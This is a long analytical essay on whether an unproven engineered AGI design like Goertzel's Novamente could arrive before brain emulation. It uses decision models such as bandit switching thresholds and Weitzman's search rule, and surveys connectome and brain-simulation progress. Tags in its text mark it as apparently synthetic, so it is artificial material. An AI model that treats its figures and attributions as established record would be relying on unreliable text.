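# Risky and conservative routes to artificial general intelligence: can an unproven design arrive first?

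## The case for the riskier route, and what risk means in it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people do. A chess program is a narrower kind of artificial intelligence, because programmers have to rewrite it before it can do anything else. People who want to build AGI disagree about how. One proposal is brain emulation, which means reproducing the brain's processes in a machine. Its most literal form, whole brain emulation, would copy one particular brain in detail. The other proposal is an engineered design, built from algorithms and architectures its makers choose, without copying a brain. Anyone who wants AGI soon has to choose between emulation, which looks more certain to succeed eventually, and an engineered design, which may never succeed but might arrive first.

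In a talk, "The Role of AGI in Cybernetic Immortality", Ben Goertzel argued for the second choice, building AGI with computer science methods. Goertzel, a mathematician by training, ran Novamente, a small software company building an AGI design of the same name. Goertzel (2007) guessed that the brain route would take until around 2040. He thought computer science methods could quite possibly produce powerful AGI by 2020, and that his own project might get there in five years "if we got enough funding and everything went right". He granted that this route was riskier, because the builders might not be smart enough and "maybe the designs we think of will fail". Its advantage was speed, since engineers would not have to wait for neuroscientists to map the brain.

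The 2020 date assumed a concerted funding effort, which Goertzel said did not exist. The New Atlantis (2009), covering a later conference, reported that he recalled a 2006 talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" and said he now had seven years left, but added that the ten had assumed people really tried. (In this literature, the singularity is the point at which smarter-than-human minds advance technology faster than people can follow.) It is hard to fault a forecaster for a conditional prediction like this, because if the money doesn't come, he can always say it was never tested, though 2020 did pass without an AGI from Novamente.

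### Whom Goertzel was answering

Goertzel introduced his dates as a potshot at Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who expected models of the brain to come first. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) forecast effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and computers that would pass the Turing test, by showing intelligence indistinguishable from a person's, by the end of the 2020s. He reasoned that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year and that researchers had already modeled a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. In an interview excerpted by Econlib (2005), he called the mid-2020s a conservative date for models of the whole brain, and said that the brain's methods would then expand the toolkit for building AI.

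So Kurzweil was not proposing to copy a brain blindly. When Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen later read him that way, Kurzweil objected, in a reply quoted in *Kurzweil Rejects Ems*, that he was looking for "biologically inspired methods that can accelerate work in AI". Goertzel spoke of emulating the brain about as loosely, meaning learning how it works and reproducing those processes, not necessarily imitating it in detail.

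Goertzel returned to the dispute in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in December 2007. *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007) credits Kurzweil with fleshing out one plausible scenario, in which human-level AI arrives first through brain emulation, and offers another, in which it arrives first through AIs that are not human-like and operate in virtual worlds. Proulx's (2007) summary of the article gives the example of talking parrots in the online world Second Life, which have a built-in motive to use language correctly and learn from thousands of human players. Goertzel objected to Kurzweil's confidence as well as his route, and wanted such predictions to come with confidence intervals. According to Proulx, he concluded that people might achieve AGI within our lifetimes, a much weaker claim than a date of 2020.

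In *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?*, another reviewer of Kurzweil's books also thought the brain route was too slow. The reviewer called Kurzweil "too conservative" on this point and expected synthetic AI well before nanotechnology made neuron-level brain scans possible.

### What the alternative looked like

Goertzel's talk, one of three in Brain, Goertzel and Sententia (2007) in *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology*, describes how far the project had got. He refers to a workshop of May 2006 as "this past May", so he probably spoke in 2006, and his five years would have run out around 2011. At the time of the talk, the team had implemented perhaps 40 percent of Novamente, mostly in its spare time since 2001, and three people were working on it full time. The software controlled a humanoid figure in a simulated 3D world, where a human teacher played fetch with it, or hid an object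 to see whether it remembered that the object still existed. The team planned to raise it through stages of development borrowed from the psychologist Jean Piaget. Goertzel estimated that a working artificial infant would take another seven to ten man-years of programming and testing.

*Ben Goertzel* (Nason, 2007), an interview from that October, describes the three main algorithms in Goertzel's design. One reasoned with probabilities, one evolved small programs to fit a specification, and one selected which pieces of knowledge should get attention at a given moment. Goertzel said that each would in principle be enough for a thinking machine, but would fail in practice because the computation it needed grew exponentially as problems got more complex. He had the algorithms pass subproblems to one another so that together they would avoid this exponential growth on all but very large and complex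 problems.

Much depended on that last step, which is a claim about how parts behave together on problems far harder than fetch. A team could work for years before finding out that it was false.

### The argument in five premises

Set out in order, the case for the riskier route is this:

1. Brain emulation is bound to work in principle.
2. The science it needs will take decades.
3. An engineered design need not wait for that science.
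4. An engineered design may fail.
5. The time it could save is worth that chance.

Goertzel stated the first four more or less outright. His choice of career implies the fifth, but he did not argue for it in the talk. He said only that this approach interested him most.

Premise 1 rests on the fact that brains are physical systems that produce general intelligence, so a machine that reproduces enough of what they do should produce it too. To the objection that the brain might exploit large-scale quantum effects, Goertzel replied that engineers would then just need to build a quantum computer. The machine would still be possible in principle, but it could take longer to build because its developers would also have to wait for a suitable quantum computer.

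Premises 1 and 2 fit together poorly. Emulation looks certain because a faithful enough copy of a brain should work whether or not anyone understands it. But Goertzel expected a long delay because nobody understood higher-level cognition, and a faithful copy would not need a theory of that. It would need very fine scans, good models of neurons and a lot of hardware. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the same point in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, where he writes that whole brain emulation would take very sophisticated technologies but "no new deep theoretical breakthrough". *Kurzweil Rejects Ems* goes further and treats copying as the likelier route if understanding how the brain is organised turns out to be slow work.

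So the two premises fit somewhat different projects. Copying a brain has to wait for instruments, but its success looks close to assured. Learning the brain's methods and rebuilding them has to wait for theory, and is less certain to succeed because researchers could get the methods wrong, so only copying can really be called the safe choice. Both projects need a prerequisite science, meaning knowledge or measurement that a route must have before its engineering can begin, and Goertzel's argument holds if either kind takes decades.

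The main quarrel with Kurzweil was over how long the science would take. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* breaks his case into three claims: scanning tools were doubling in resolution each year, databases of brain data were doubling in size about as fast, and working models followed closely behind the data. His case depends most on the third claim, which is also the hardest to check because, as AI Impacts points out, nobody had good enough measures of progress in neuroscience to settle it. Allen disagreed with Kurzweil. In the reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, he thought a detailed scientific understanding of the brain was unlikely even by 2045. Goertzel's guess of 2040 is moderate by comparison.

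The size of this disagreement matters for premise 5. On Goertzel's own dates, engineering saves twenty years. If Kurzweil was right about the neuroscience, it saves between five and nine, and saving five years might not justify the gamble even if saving twenty would.

Allen listed three ways to get the software for human-level AI: understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Goertzel claimed that the third does not depend on the other two. His design borrowed from psychology, but only existing results, so it did not have to wait for new ones. He even thought an engineered AGI might arrive first and then help people to scan the brain. Premise 3 is easy to overread, because none of this shows that the existing results were enough. If science had no account of higher-level cognition, the engineers had to supply one themselves and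 be right about it. Premise 4 follows almost directly, because engineers who do not wait for science to supply that account risk getting it wrong.

Goertzel did not always sound as if he believed premise 4. When Nason asked why Novamente would succeed where others failed, he answered, "Basically, we got the AGI design right". In the talk, as Brain and colleagues printed it, he described his own path as a "well charted" set of steps, while emulation relied on "a whole bunch of unknown stuff" about brain mapping and nanotechnology. Yet a few minutes earlier he had called the engineered route the riskier of the two.

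### Three meanings of "well understood"

An unproven design can reach artificial general intelligence first, because people call a route well understood for different reasons. Sometimes they mean that an existing example proves the goal possible. Sometimes they mean that progress is predictable, so a given amount of money and time produces a known amount of improvement. And sometimes they mean that people know why the method works and can say what would make it fail.

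The three diverge when applied to actual routes, such as brain emulation, a hand-built cognitive architecture like Novamente, and a scaled language model. A hand-built architecture specifies the parts of a mind, such as memory and reasoning, and how they connect. A language model is a program that learns to predict text, and scaling means improving it by using more computation and data in a known training recipe. It also counts as an engineered design, though training rather than the designer determines most of what ends up inside it.

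| Route | Does an example prove the goal possible? | Is progress predictable? | Do people know why it works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation | Yes, and the example doubles as the blueprint | Disputed | Mostly not, and a copy may not need it |
| Hand-built architecture | Yes for the goal, no for the method | No | In theory, before any test |
| Scaled language model | Yes for the goal; earlier models show how far the method has come | Yes for prediction error, less so for skills | Only in part |

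The brain shows that general intelligence is possible, whether researchers copy a brain or engineer a new design. Emulation's special advantage is that its builders can go back and examine the working example. Emulation is much worse at explaining intelligence. Drew McDermott, a critic of Kurzweil whom Goertzel was also answering, objected that we still wouldn't understand human intelligence even after scanning a brain into a computer. That seems right, and it is a problem for Kurzweil, who wanted to extract the brain's methods, but it doesn't show that the copy would fail to think.

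Novamente had the opposite profile. Goertzel could say what each algorithm was for and why it needed the others, and he had a 350-page manuscript explaining it. His path was well charted in that sense, but he didn't yet know that the design would work. He told Nason that most past AGI projects had gone wrong for purely conceptual reasons, not for lack of hardware or money. He meant this as an argument for getting the concepts right first, but it could as easily have worried him, since the people behind those projects presumably thought their concepts were right too. The development time was also hard to predict. Goertzel remarked in the talk that Microsoft couldn't tell how long its next version of Windows would take, and Microsoft already had earlier versions that worked.

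Predictability is a strength of language models. A model's error in predicting text falls along a fairly smooth curve as computation and data grow, and developers can estimate it before they pay for training. They find it harder to predict which skills will come with a given drop in error, and they can't tell from the curve alone whether it leads to AGI. They can also write down every step of the training and still be unable to derive from it why the finished model manages one task and fails at a similar one.

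### Three meanings of "risk"

Goertzel called the engineered route higher risk "in a sense", and he was right to qualify the claim. He meant the risk of never succeeding, either because the builders might not be smart enough or because the designs might fail. These two worries differ. A viable design is one that would reach the goal if people pursued it long enough, so a weak team can hand it on to a better one. A dead end cannot reach the goal however much anyone spends on it. Six years in, the builders may not be able to tell which kind of design they have.

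A second meaning of risk is the spread of arrival times, where arrival time is the number of years until a route reaches its goal. A route can be nearly certain to succeed and still have an arrival time that is very hard to predict. For the brain route, Kurzweil's mid-2020s and Allen's doubts about 2045 are at least twenty years apart. Disagreement between forecasters isn't the same as the uncertainty any one of them should have, but it is a reason to distrust a narrow range. The shape of the spread also differs between the two routes. Emulation lacked several of its instruments in 2007, so one could say with some confidence that it would not happen within a few years. An engineered design had no such minimum wait, since somebody might conceivably find the right idea early, though it was also possible that nobody ever would. That wide spread is attractive to a person who cares mostly about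 arriving first. An investor may prefer a narrow one, and when Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described scaling as a low-risk way to invest, he was praising the narrow spread of results from a given investment.

The third meaning of risk is the harm that a successful AGI could do. Goertzel leaves this out when he compares the two routes, although he knew about it. One scenario in his journal article is named after Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. He was also director of research at the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on making AGI beneficial. He told Nason that the Novamente team thought about ethics but was "first and foremost concerned with making the AGI".

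The route most likely to fail need not be the most harmful. Eth (2017) compares the safety of three paths: AGI built from the ground up, AGI based loosely on the principles of the brain, and whole brain emulation. He cites Bostrom's earlier argument that the second path, called neuromorphic, is the least safe. That path is also the closest to what Kurzweil had in mind, and it can look like a sensible compromise between copying the brain and ignoring it.

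Harm of this kind also depends on the design working, so it can become more likely as the chance of failure falls. A dead end wastes money and careers, but it never produces the machine that people fear. A grant that turns a doomed project into a promising one lowers the funder's risk of failure and may raise the risk of harm to everyone else. Premise 5 sets the years saved against the chance of failure, but leaves out what the machine might do if the design works.

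## When an uncertain route has the earlier expected arrival

Whether the high-risk design is worth trying depends on how many years it could save, how likely it is to fail, and what the team can do if it fails. In a simple model of this trade-off, brain emulation, the conservative route, takes D years on average. The high-risk design is viable with probability p and otherwise never succeeds. A viable design takes m years on average, with the same small chance of success in each year of work, however long the team has already spent on it (an exponential waiting time).

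Economists have used similar models for research for some time. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, analysed a risky option that might pay off after an exponentially distributed time. (A bandit here is a slot machine whose payout rate the gambler can only discover by playing.)

Goertzel's talk, which appeared in 2007, gave dates of 2040 for emulation and 2020 for computer science methods. Counted from 2007, these give D = 33, treated as fixed, and m = 13. Treating 2020 as an average stretches his claim, since he only called it a possibility. On this reading, a viable design would have an even chance of arriving within nine years and about a one in three chance of arriving within the five years he hoped for.

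### Faster by which measure?

If a team working on the design has no fallback, its mean arrival time is infinite for any p below 1, because it might never arrive. Even when p is 0.9, the team has a one in ten chance of waiting forever. Judged by mean arrival time, the design ranks below a project that is sure to succeed but takes a thousand years, which suggests that the mean is a poor measure for a team with no fallback.

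The median might seem safer. It is the date by which the chance of having arrived reaches one half. For the design, the chance of arrival by year t is

p × (1 − e^(−t/m)),

which climbs towards p and never gets there. So the design has a median only if p exceeds one half. With p = 0.6 the median is about 23 years, ten years ahead of emulation, although the mean is still infinite. With p = 0.2 there is no median at all, yet the design has a 17 percent chance of arriving by 2030 and emulation has none.

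Another test is whether, for every possible date, the same route is more likely to have arrived by then. *Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer, 2026) compares whole distributions of breakthrough times in this way. Neither route passes the test here, because the design is ahead until year 33 and emulation is ahead after that. Goertzel's remark that the engineered route had the potential to go really fast was about the early part of this comparison. Whether that route is faster overall depends on the measure used.

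### Working on both at once

The infinite mean disappears as soon as somebody else is working on emulation. Suppose a funder pays for both routes from the start, and p is only 0.2. The design then arrives first with probability

0.2 × (1 − e^(−33/13)) ≈ 0.18.

In those cases it takes about ten years on average and arrives nearly 23 years before emulation would have. An 18 percent chance of saving 23 years lowers the expected first arrival by about 4.2 years, from 33 years to about 28.8.

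Any p above zero helps in this set-up, since emulation still arrives in year 33 if the design is a dead end. The funder only has to decide whether 4.2 years are worth the cost of a second team. (Rivalry between teams complicates this, because they may hide results from one another.)

### One team that has to choose

Now suppose there is only one team, and emulation takes 33 years from the day the team turns to it. Let q be the team's current belief that the design is viable. If the team gives the design another short spell of s years, the chance of success in that spell is q × s/m. Success would save the D years that emulation would have taken, and otherwise the team has lost s years. So it should carry on if

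(q × s/m) × D > s, which simplifies to q > m/D.

With Goertzel's dates, m/D is 13/33, or about 0.39. A team that gives the design a 20 percent chance of being viable should therefore never start on it, even though the design was worth 4.2 years as a second project at the same odds.

Das and Klein (2020), in *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?*, reach the same rule in a model of two firms in a patent race. Each firm can use an established method with a known rate of success, or an innovative one that is either faster or never succeeds. If the firms are equally able, they use the innovative method only while its expected rate of success, given what they currently believe, is higher than the established method's. This also minimises the expected time to a breakthrough. In the terms used here, the firms compare q/m with 1/D.

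The belief q should fall as years pass without success. A dead end never succeeds, while a viable design goes t years without success with probability e^(−t/m). By Bayes' rule, t years without success therefore multiply the odds that the design is viable by e^(−t/m), so every 13 years divide them by about 2.7. A team that starts with p = 0.6 has odds of 1.5 to 1 and reaches the threshold of 0.39, or odds of 0.65 to 1, after about 10.9 years. It then switches to emulation permanently, because each year spent on emulation reduces the time the design could save.

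The table follows this design, with p = 0.6, for teams that give up at different times.

| Gives up after | Belief by then | Chance of having succeeded | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 0.60 | 0% | 33.0 years |
| 5 years | 0.51 | 19% | 31.2 years |
| 10.9 years | 0.39 | 34% | 30.5 years |
| 20 years | 0.24 | 47% | 31.6 years |
| 30 years | 0.13 | 54% | 34.2 years |
| Never | Falls towards 0 | Rises towards 60% | Infinite |

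Switching away from the unproven design at the right moment cuts the expected wait from infinite to 30.5 years, which is only two and a half years shorter than if the team had never tried the design. A team that stays with the design for 26 years before switching loses that entire advantage.

The best plan by this measure often finishes late. In about two cases out of three, the team gives up on the design after 10.9 years and finishes emulation in year 44, eleven years later than if it had started with emulation. In roughly a quarter of all cases, it abandons a design that would have worked. The median arrival is therefore about 44 years, later than going straight to emulation (33) or never giving up on the design (23). People who agreed about every probability would still run this team quite differently depending on whether they cared about the median or the mean.

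### How a team learns that it has failed

In the model so far, the only sign of a dead end is that nothing happens. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) instead assumes that a risky line of research eventually produces a good or bad result, and that a firm that gets a bad one knows it has reached a dead end.

If the design has this property and either verdict takes 13 years on average, the expected total is 13 years plus a 40 percent chance of another 33, which comes to 26.2 years instead of 30.5. The team should still start only if p exceeds m/D, but it has no reason to give up before the verdict, because the lack of a verdict is equally likely whether or not the design is viable. If the team knew at the outset whether the design was viable, the expected total would fall to 21 years. A test that identifies an unviable design early can therefore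 save years, even though it does nothing to make the design work.

Novamente looks closer to the silent case, since a game of fetch couldn't show whether its algorithms would work together on hard problems.

Most projects fall in between and produce both encouraging and discouraging results. *On the Optimal Amount of Experimentation in Sequential Decision Problems* (2009) studies such a case, where an option of unknown quality gives both good and bad results. The best policy is again to stay with the risky option while belief in it exceeds a cut-off, then switch permanently. But when belief can recover, it can be worth continuing somewhat below the break-even point, because the next few results might be good.

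The exponential wait is also too simple because it gives the design a chance of success from the first day. A real team has to build the design before it can work, so a lack of success during that time is only weak evidence against it. For the same reason, the clock should count years of serious work, not calendar years. Goertzel had three people working full time at the time of the talk, so a sceptic can't count thirteen years of failure against Novamente just because 2020 has passed. A funder who wants to use the rule would need to agree with the builders beforehand on what counts as a year of serious work.

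### When emulation may fail too

Under Premise 1, emulation is bound to work in principle, but an emulation project can still fail in practice. Let r be the probability that the project is viable. Without a further fallback, both routes now have an infinite expected arrival time, so the earlier derivation no longer applies.

The simplest fix is to give emulation an exponentially distributed wait too, and have the team work on whichever route has the higher current rate of success. The team then works on the design while q/m exceeds r/D, or equivalently while q > r × m/D. If r is 0.8, the threshold drops from 0.39 to about 0.32. The team's confidence in emulation also falls during years of unsuccessful work on it, so the team may later return to the design it had dropped. If the two routes are independent and the team loses nothing by switching, this policy maximizes its chance of success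 by any given date, so the mean and median no longer favor different choices.

### Deadlines and impatience

Suppose again that emulation is certain to succeed and takes exactly 33 years, but that the team only cares about finishing by a deadline. If the deadline is in 20 years, emulation would finish too late, so the team should try the design however doubtful it is. With p = 0.2, the design has about a 16 percent chance of meeting that deadline. If the deadline is in 33 years, the team should start on emulation today. If it is in 40 years, the team can spend seven years on the design and still finish emulation on time, so trying the design first does not lower its chance of meeting the deadline. As the deadline gets closer, the team may therefore switch from trying the design first to starting with emulation, and then back to the design.

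A less abrupt way to include time is discounting, which counts a result for less the later it comes. At a discount rate ρ, an AGI that arrives in year t is worth e^(−ρt) of what it would be worth today. One that never arrives is worth zero, so no infinities appear. Write V for the value today of starting on emulation, which is e^(−33ρ). Success with the design would gain the team 1 − V, while each year of delay costs it about ρV. It should keep trying while

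q > m × ρV/(1 − V).

The threshold is 0.23 at a discount rate of 3 percent a year and 0.15 at 5 percent, so a more impatient team should be more willing to take the uncertain route. If emulation also has a 20 percent chance of failing, with no fallback, the threshold at 3 percent drops to 0.16.

Impatience favors the unproven design because emulation has a minimum wait. A certain result 33 years away loses most of its value under discounting, whereas the design might succeed next year. In Das and Klein's model, by contrast, the established method might also succeed next year, and the threshold for equally able firms is the same at every discount rate. So the argument from impatience holds only if emulation is certain to be slow, not just slow on average.

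### Weitzman's rule

In the arrival model, both routes lead to the same prize. Research projects often also differ in the size of the prize, and Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) gives a rule for choosing among them. Each project is a closed box. Opening a box has a known cost and may take time, and the searcher can't see the reward until the box is open. She can stop at any time and keep the best reward she has found. Economists call this Pandora's box problem, after Weitzman's name for the searcher.

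Each project, or box, has a reservation value z. A searcher who already held a reward of z would be indifferent between stopping and opening that box. Ignoring delay, the cost of opening the box equals the expected gain above z. The searcher opens the box with the highest z first and stops once she holds a reward greater than the z of every box still closed.

Take two projects that each cost 1. One pays 10 for certain, and the other pays 50 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Either is worth 9 on average by itself. The safe project's z is 9, because with 9 in hand the searcher would pay 1 to gain 1. The gamble's z is 45, because a 20 percent chance of gaining 5 is also worth 1. So the rule puts the gamble first, and the sums bear it out:

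- Gamble first: pay 1, then collect 50 with probability 0.2, or else pay 1 more and take the 10. This averages −1 + 10 + 0.8 × 9 = 16.2.
- Safe project first: pay 1, hold the 10, then pay 1 for the gamble anyway. This averages −2 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 10 = 16.0.

The difference of 0.2 is the average saving from starting with the gamble, since one time in five the searcher avoids the cost of the safe project. The gamble goes first, even though it is no more valuable than the safe project, because a win makes the safe project unnecessary. If the searcher started with the safe project and got 10, it would still be worth trying the gamble.

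*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) describes a later proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that gives a quick way to check such sums. The method caps each reward at its project's z, then averages the larger capped reward over the possible outcomes. Here the larger capped reward is 45 with probability 0.2 and 9 otherwise, so the average is again 16.2.

Weitzman's own example has a research department looking for a cheaper way to make some product:

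| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Research cost | 15 | 20 |
| Periods needed | 1 | 2 |
| Possible savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 |
| Value if it is the only project | 55.5 | 19.7 |

At an interest rate of 10 percent per period, starting with omega is worth 56.3 and starting with alpha is worth 55.9, even though alpha is cheaper and quicker, has the higher average and the better worst case, and varies less. Weitzman expected most economists and engineers to start with alpha. Omega is the better start because a success with it ends the search, whereas if alpha yields only 55, the department will want to try omega anyway.

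Omega ranks only slightly ahead of alpha, with a reservation value of about 58.0 against 55.8 under Weitzman's formula. Without the delays and the interest, the values would be 140 and 70, so omega's second period of waiting removes nearly all of its lead. The case for researching omega first also depends on having alpha as a fallback. Omega is worth 19.7 by itself, and the option of turning to alpha if it fails adds more than 36. If the department could research only one of them, it should choose alpha.

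This result doesn't carry over directly to an unproven AGI design. Omega goes first because its prize is larger, whereas an engineered AGI and an emulated one are roughly the same prize. When all projects would yield the same prize, Weitzman shows that the searcher should start with the one that has the highest probability of success per unit of cost, as in a search for a lost object. If cost is measured in years of work, that means comparing p/m with 1/D, which gives the same threshold of 0.39. The design's prize can be larger only if it arrives sooner, so the case for starting with it depends on how much an earlier arrival is worth.

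The rule also does not depend on how bad the poor outcomes are. Shifting probability among rewards below z leaves z unchanged, since the searcher would pass over those rewards anyway. A footnote in the paper adds a chance that investigating a project causes a catastrophic accident that wipes out all rewards and ends the search. In the two-project example, a 10 percent chance of such an accident lowers the gamble's z from 45 to about 29, still well above 9. This counts only the searcher's lost rewards, so harm to anyone else would have to be added separately.

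Weitzman called many of his assumptions unrealistic. The searcher knows the probabilities, costs and delays, or at least their averages. She is neutral about risk, has no deadline, opens one box at a time, can always go back to an earlier reward and collects nothing until she stops. No new boxes appear. She pays for each box in full before seeing its contents, and learns nothing about the other boxes from what she finds. He warned that the rule does not readily generalise, and *A more general Pandora's rule?* (2015) examines which other objectives a version of it can serve.

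Independence between projects looks like the weakest assumption for AGI. Years of brain research that fell short of an emulation could still help to design a mind. Weitzman had no simple rule for such cases, but he thought it plausible that a project should move up the order if it teaches the searcher about the others, which here favours emulation. The rule against backing out matters too, but relaxing it favours the unproven design, because a team that can drop a failing design halfway risks less by trying it.

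### Whose probability is it?

All of these calculations start from p, and a new design's builders are usually best placed to estimate it. Goertzel gave no probability in his talk. He offered 2020 as a number "not quite out of a hat" and said he had no time to explain his reasoning. Even an honest estimate from the builders can be too high, because people who doubt a design mostly go to work on something else, leaving those who rate it highly.

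Years of failure would correct an inflated p only slowly. A team that begins at 0.9 would need about 34 years without success before its p fell to 0.39, and by then it could have finished the emulation. Goertzel's remark that his team had basically got the design right suggests a starting p of about 0.9. A sceptic who begins at 0.2 never tries the design, so he never gets evidence that might change his mind.

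In this example, overestimating the probability of success delays the expected arrival more than underestimating it. A team that puts the probability at 0.6 when it should be 0.2 follows the rule and tries the design for 10.9 years. Its expected arrival is 39.4 years, 6.4 years later than if it had gone straight to emulation. A team that makes the opposite mistake has an expected arrival 2.5 years later than it could have had. With these dates, a lone team that can't tell which mistake it is making should lean towards emulation. A second team working alongside an emulation project doesn't need this caution, because its failure wouldn't delay that project.

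The estimate of m has the same problem. If a viable design would take 26 years on average instead of 13, the threshold doubles to 0.79, and a team that puts the chance of viability at 0.6 shouldn't begin. Goertzel supplied both dates, so his optimism could affect both the estimated chance that the design works and the estimated time it needs. His countdown from ten years to seven, reported by The New Atlantis, would fit a project on schedule, but if a design has a constant chance of success each year, the expected wait doesn't shrink just because time has passed.

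## Brain emulation as the conservative route

The arrival model assumed that emulation would take 33 years and largely assumed that it would succeed. Both assumptions came from Goertzel, who had already chosen the other route. Nearly twenty years of later brain research is relevant to both assumptions, but in different ways for the two projects called emulation.

Goertzel's version has to wait for better instruments and for a theory of how the brain thinks, which he thought was still missing in 2011. He told Dambrot (2011), in *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source*, that nobody knew enough neuroscience to drive AI design, and that neuroscientists had told him the same.

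Bostrom's outline of whole brain emulation, in The Conversation, starts with freezing or vitrifying a brain and cutting it into thin slices. Microscopes photograph the slices, software extracts the wiring, and programmers add a model of how each type of neuron behaves. A supercomputer then runs the result. Bostrom also expected that people attempting this would probably learn enough about the brain's principles to build a brain-inspired AI before they had even a crude emulation. If he is right, many who start on the conservative route will switch to brain-inspired AI before completing an emulation.

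### The four steps

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into recording brain activity, mapping the wiring, and building a model that runs. A fourth requirement is a computer to run the model.

Researchers record activity in a living animal, either with electrodes or by engineering neurons to glow when they fire and filming them. They need these recordings to set the model's parameters, and later to check the finished model against activity that wasn't used to build it. The best recordings in mice follow about a million neurons, some 20 times a second. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) puts the requirement at 200 samples a second from every neuron. On those figures, today's recordings fall short by a factor of about 700 for a mouse and 860,000 for a person.

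Laboratories map a brain's wiring after death. They preserve the brain chemically, slice it, image every slice with an electron microscope, and use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the tracing. According to Schons, this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has more branches. The finished map, called a connectome, shows which neurons connect, but electron microscopes capture little about the molecules that determine how strongly one neuron affects another.

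The model represents each neuron as a set of equations. A simple version adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold, while a detailed one tracks the channels that let charge through the cell's membrane. Even a simple neuron has between 100 and 10,000 adjustable numbers, many of which cannot be determined from the wiring alone.

Computation is now the smallest of the four problems. Schons estimates that simulating a mouse brain with the simplest model neurons would take about 20 graphics processors, and a human brain about 20,000. The human simulation would run slowly, however, because the processors would spend most of their time moving data.

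Recording neural activity is the hardest part of brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording at the level of single neurons to remain extremely challenging in mammals for the foreseeable future, whereas dead tissue can be imaged for as long as necessary. Anyone emulating a mammal's brain will therefore have to infer how its neurons behave from their structure and chemistry, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. This weakens Bostrom's claim that emulation needs no deep theoretical breakthrough. Emulation still depends on a theory that predicts a neuron's behaviour from its anatomy, although this is much less than a theory of thought.

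### The 2008 roadmap

Most of this work refers back to *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, which Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published in 2008. Zanichelli and colleagues use its distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original, while an emulation also produces them through the same internal processes, down to some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, the model would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

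The roadmap also listed possible levels of detail and marked the ones its authors found most plausible. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 study guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a copy might need only the connections and basic neuron models, or it might also need membrane states or the concentrations of neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons. In the book, Bostrom thought that incremental progress could deliver the scanning, image interpretation and hardware by very roughly mid-century.

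The tools for brain emulation have improved since 2008. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that neural recordings now contain about a hundred times more data. Reconstructing a neuron cost about $16,500 for the first worm map in the 1980s and about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. But nobody has yet recorded every spike from at least 90 percent of the neurons in any animal.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

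Two large projects promised a much faster schedule than the roadmap's. Blue Brain, led by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, used IBM supercomputers to simulate a cortical column, a small cylinder of the brain's outer layer. In 2011, Dambrot understood the project's aim to be emulating a whole human neocortex within about eight years.

Goertzel admired the work but thought people had misread it. He considered it valuable that Markram's team had adjusted the equations for charge flowing along a neuron to fit its own measurements. But the simulated column matched a real one only statistically, so a particular input would not necessarily produce the same output in both. Goertzel compared this to a simulation of his own speech that sounded right to an acoustic analyst but had lost the information.

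The Human Brain Project, which Markram also helped to launch, began in 2013. *The fly in the digital machine* (2026), a sceptical commentary, says the project promised to simulate a human brain within a decade and attracted $1 billion. About 750 neuroscientists signed an open letter attacking the project in 2014, and it closed in 2023 without reaching that goal.

This is strong evidence against the promised dates but much weaker evidence against emulation. In 2013 the only animal with a complete wiring map was a worm, and even now the largest well-studied piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre. A simulation of a human brain therefore had to use guessed connections. The biggest simulation so far, which Schons describes, also used guessed connections. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 processors, for about five minutes of brain time at 1/120th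 of normal speed. They extrapolated the wiring from one author's MRI brain scan, which was far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron five to ten times fewer connections than it really has. Years earlier, IBM had similarly simulated a network the size of a cat's brain, which Goertzel pointed out was wired at random.

### What researchers have mapped and run

The newest complete map is of a male fruit fly. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) reports 166,700 neurons in a brain and nerve cord joined by an intact neck, so researchers can trace a circuit from the eyes to the legs. Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* reports 124 million connections and a year of imaging on seven electron microscopes. Turning the images into a map took the equivalent of 44 years of human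 labour. A map of the female brain, with about 140,000 neurons, came out in 2024.

The table sets out the position by animal, mainly from Schons and from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once | What models do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete, about ten individuals | About half | Reproduce basic behaviours in a simulated body |
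| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, correction under way | About 80% of the brain, too slowly to catch each spike | Predict how one circuit controls eye position; follow moving scenery |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete, male and female | Tens of thousands | Predict responses in feeding, grooming and vision |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex | About a million | Imitate pieces, such as 50,000 neurons of visual cortex |
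| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, barely corrected | Tiny samples from patients | Run at full size on guessed wiring |

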